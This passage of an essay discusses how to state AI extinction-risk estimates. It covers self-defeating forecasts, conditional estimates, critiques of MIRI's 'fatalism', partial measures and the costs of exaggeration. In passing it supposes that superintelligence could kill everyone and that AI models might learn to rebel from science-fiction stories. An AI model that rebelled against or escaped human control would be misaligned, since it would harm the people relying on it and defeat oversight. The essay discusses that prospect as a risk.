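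His other evidence is the response to his and Yudkowsky's book before it came out. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. This is some evidence that blunt warnings can win respect. It doesn't show much about whether they discourage people, because someone can praise a frightening book and then do nothing.

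### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can be *self-defeating*, meaning that people's response to it makes it wrong. Suppose a levee has a 60% chance of failing if the town does nothing, and every ten percentage points in the official forecast frighten residents into enough sandbagging to lower the risk by five points. If the town's engineer publishes 60%, the risk falls to 30%, and the forecast looks alarmist. If the engineer anticipates the response and publishes 30%, residents do only half as much work and the risk is 45%. Only a forecast of 40% would match the resulting risk, but the town would be safer if the engineer published 60%.

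Despair can make a forecast *self-fulfilling* instead. Suppose the residents of another town will give up if the forecast is above 80% and fill sandbags otherwise. The risk is 30% if they work and 90% if they don't. A forecast of either 30% or 90% will then be accurate, so an engineer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one over the other.

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could be self-fulfilling if enough of the people who might have prevented a catastrophe came to believe it. That is easier to imagine among the heads of governments and AI companies than among the general public, most of whom were not working on prevention anyway. Amodei also mentions that AI models might learn to rebel from the many science-fiction stories about rebellious AI in their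 training data.

Amodei uses "doomerism" to cover religious language and extravagant demands as well as the belief that doom is inevitable. He also blames sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for a political backlash. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this kind of criticism condemns anyone who speaks too plainly. The two complaints are partly about different things, because a speaker can give a very high risk estimate without using religious language or making extravagant demands.

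Self-defeating forecasts are hard to recognize afterwards. In the 1990s, experts warned that computers would fail at the start of 2000. The world spent about $100 billion preparing, and little went wrong. Pinker regards the warnings as a false alarm, because many countries and small businesses that hadn't prepared had no problems either. The critique of his chapter argues that some concerns were legitimate, and quotes the forecaster Paul Saffo's complaint that "you never get credit for the disasters you avert". Pinker's comparison is good evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, but it can't show that all of it was. People who warn about AI would face the same difficulty if the world took their advice and survived.

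### Conditional estimates

The engineer in the second town could avoid the problem by telling residents that the risk is 30% if they fill sandbags and 90% if they don't. Both statements remain true whatever the residents decide. These are *conditional estimates*, which give the risk if people act in a particular way. An *unconditional estimate* is a single figure that already includes a guess about how people will respond.

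For AI, suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 80% if nothing changes and 30% if governments pass a given policy, and thinks the policy has a 20% chance of passing. The unconditional estimate is

(0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 64% + 6% = 70%

The policy could lower the risk from 80% to 30%, but someone who hears only the overall estimate of 70% can't tell that, because very different beliefs can produce the same estimate.

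| Risk if nothing changes | Risk if the policy passes | Chance that it passes | Unconditional estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| 95% | 45% | 50% | 70% | 50 points |
| 72% | 62% | 20% | 70% | 10 points |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 70% | None |

Readers can also use the gap to estimate the value of campaigning. If a campaign raises the policy's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, the overall risk falls by a tenth of the gap. That is five points for the forecaster in the top row and one point for the one who sees a 10-point gap. A person deciding whether to join needs to know both how much the policy would help and how much one more campaigner would improve its chances of passing.

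Separating the numbers also helps people understand why an estimate has changed. If the policy's chance of passing fell from 20% to 5%, the forecaster's 70% would rise to 77.5%, although the technology was no more dangerous than before. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction about climate change. Humanity's response has reduced the risk by lowering emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which shows that action works. Scientists have also found evidence that temperatures will respond less to emissions than they had feared. That finding doesn't show that action works, because it means the risk was always lower than they thought.

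A conditional estimate can still mislead. A forecaster might put the risk at 30% if a policy passes and 80% if it doesn't. But perhaps only unusually competent governments would pass the policy, and under such governments the risk would be 45% even without it. The policy itself would then remove just 15 points, and the rest of the 50-point gap would come from having better governments. Forecasters can reduce this problem by estimating the risk under the same governments with and without the policy.

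Conditional estimates won't make every message encouraging. If a forecaster puts the risk at 95% without any action and 93% with the best available policy, giving both numbers makes that bleak view clearer. Journalists may also quote only the higher figure. But many people with a high P(doom) think the right action would greatly reduce the risk, and they can give both numbers without softening either.

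### Whether MIRI's warnings are fatalistic

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, call the narrative of Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, MIRI, "explicitly fatalistic". They compare MIRI's *The Problem* with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They find that MIRI presents human disempowerment or extinction as virtually certain without immediate, radical action.

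The words "without immediate, radical action" make the claim conditional. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for an international halt, whereas a true fatalist would see none. They also find fatalism in Andreessen's faith in markets and in DAIR's view that AI will entrench inequality unless people resist. By that standard, almost anyone who says things will go badly unless people change course is a fatalist.

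MIRI's defenders can point out that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. Soares hopes that readers will help humanity "decide to do something else". MIRI's 2024 strategy update describes growing interest among policymakers as "a glimmer of hope".

The more certain someone is that superintelligence would kill everyone if built, the more reason they have to prevent it from being built. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds it, and an international agreement would cut this to 50%. The agreement would lower the overall risk from 85.5% to 47.5% if building superintelligence carries a 95% chance of killing everyone, but only from 18% to 10% if that chance is 20%.

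That reply doesn't fully answer the charge, because a listener who is certain that someone will build superintelligence can still conclude from "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" that everyone will die. Oldenburg and Papyshev also object, more convincingly, that MIRI presents a global off-switch as the only workable answer. Somebody who accepts MIRI's argument but considers the agreement this would require politically impossible has nothing left to try. It is unknown whether readers react this way, since Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text from each group and didn't study its readers.

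### Partial measures and inevitability

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that people who worry about AI may underestimate what they can do because they tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. For example, they may dismiss a delay as worthless because it can't last forever, or a regulation because it won't stop every dangerous project. Grace calls this a weak guess and says it is very possibly unfair, but the mistake is worth avoiding whether or not it is common.

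The earlier example of eleven companies shows how much a partial measure could achieve. If the companies' systems have equal and independent chances of causing a catastrophe, and the total risk is 95%, a rule that stops five of the companies lowers the risk to about 80%. The chance of survival rises from 5% to almost 20%, even though six dangerous projects continue.

The calculation depends heavily on projects failing independently. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, every project might fail for the same reason, and stopping five of them would mostly gain time, which could still be valuable if researchers or governments used it well. People may therefore dismiss partial measures because they disagree with Grace about how AI would fail, and not just out of a bad mental habit.

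Grace also disputes the idea that technology advances regardless of what people want. She lists nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering among the valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that societies can restrain a profitable or useful technology, but not that restraint would be as easy for AI, which companies and governments are competing intensely to develop.

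Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, makes a similar case about AI's spread through everyday life in *Down with AI doom* (2026). She argues that *technological determinism*, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it, hides the decisions of powerful people and makes change "seem inevitable when it is actually a choice". In a survey by her institute, 70% of respondents thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible for them. Yet she also describes people suing over copyright, marching against data centres and writing to members of Parliament. People can feel unable to avoid AI as individuals and still think collective action is worthwhile.

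Devlin's argument is useful for anyone stating a high estimate, even though she is not writing about extinction and consumer pressure might do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model. People who will probably do something can still choose not to. A doctor can predict that a patient will almost certainly keep smoking without believing that the patient can't quit. A forecaster can likewise put the chance that companies build superintelligence at 90% and add that they could decide not to.

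### Raising estimates to recruit people

Campaigners who find that fear attracts recruits may be tempted to give a higher figure than they believe, but this works only while people trust them. In the first levee example, an engineer who published 100% would frighten residents into lowering the risk to 10%, while an accurate forecast would result in a risk of 40%. If the town later learned it was deceived, it might ignore the next warning.

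Exaggeration also harms honest speakers. Suppose half of the people who say "60%" mean it, while the other half believe 20%. A listener who knows this but can't tell them apart should treat every "60%" as 40%. Honest speakers then sound less worried than they are, and the exaggerators have a reason to say 80% next time. Inflated numbers may not attract many recruits either, since readers in the Oxford experiment found the frightening article less credible than the others.

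People who believe an inflated figure may act on it in harmful ways. Pinker blames fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union for setting off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. He also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified partly by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. An exaggerated P(doom) could similarly lead a government to take a gamble that would make sense only if catastrophe were nearly certain.

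Even sincere forecasts can damage trust when they fail. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that an overconfident, serial predictor of doom can still be right. Listeners who remember the failed prediction, though, can't easily tell whether a new one is an honest mistake, an exaggeration or correct.

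Listeners can't check a P(doom) estimate against the outcome in time for the result to be useful. Even if humanity survives, they won't know whether a 95% estimate was wrong or the 5% chance of survival came true. They can check the speaker's reasons and assumptions, and the accuracy of the speaker's shorter-term forecasts about AI capabilities or government decisions. A speaker who publishes these along with the 95% estimate gives people some basis for deciding how much to believe it.
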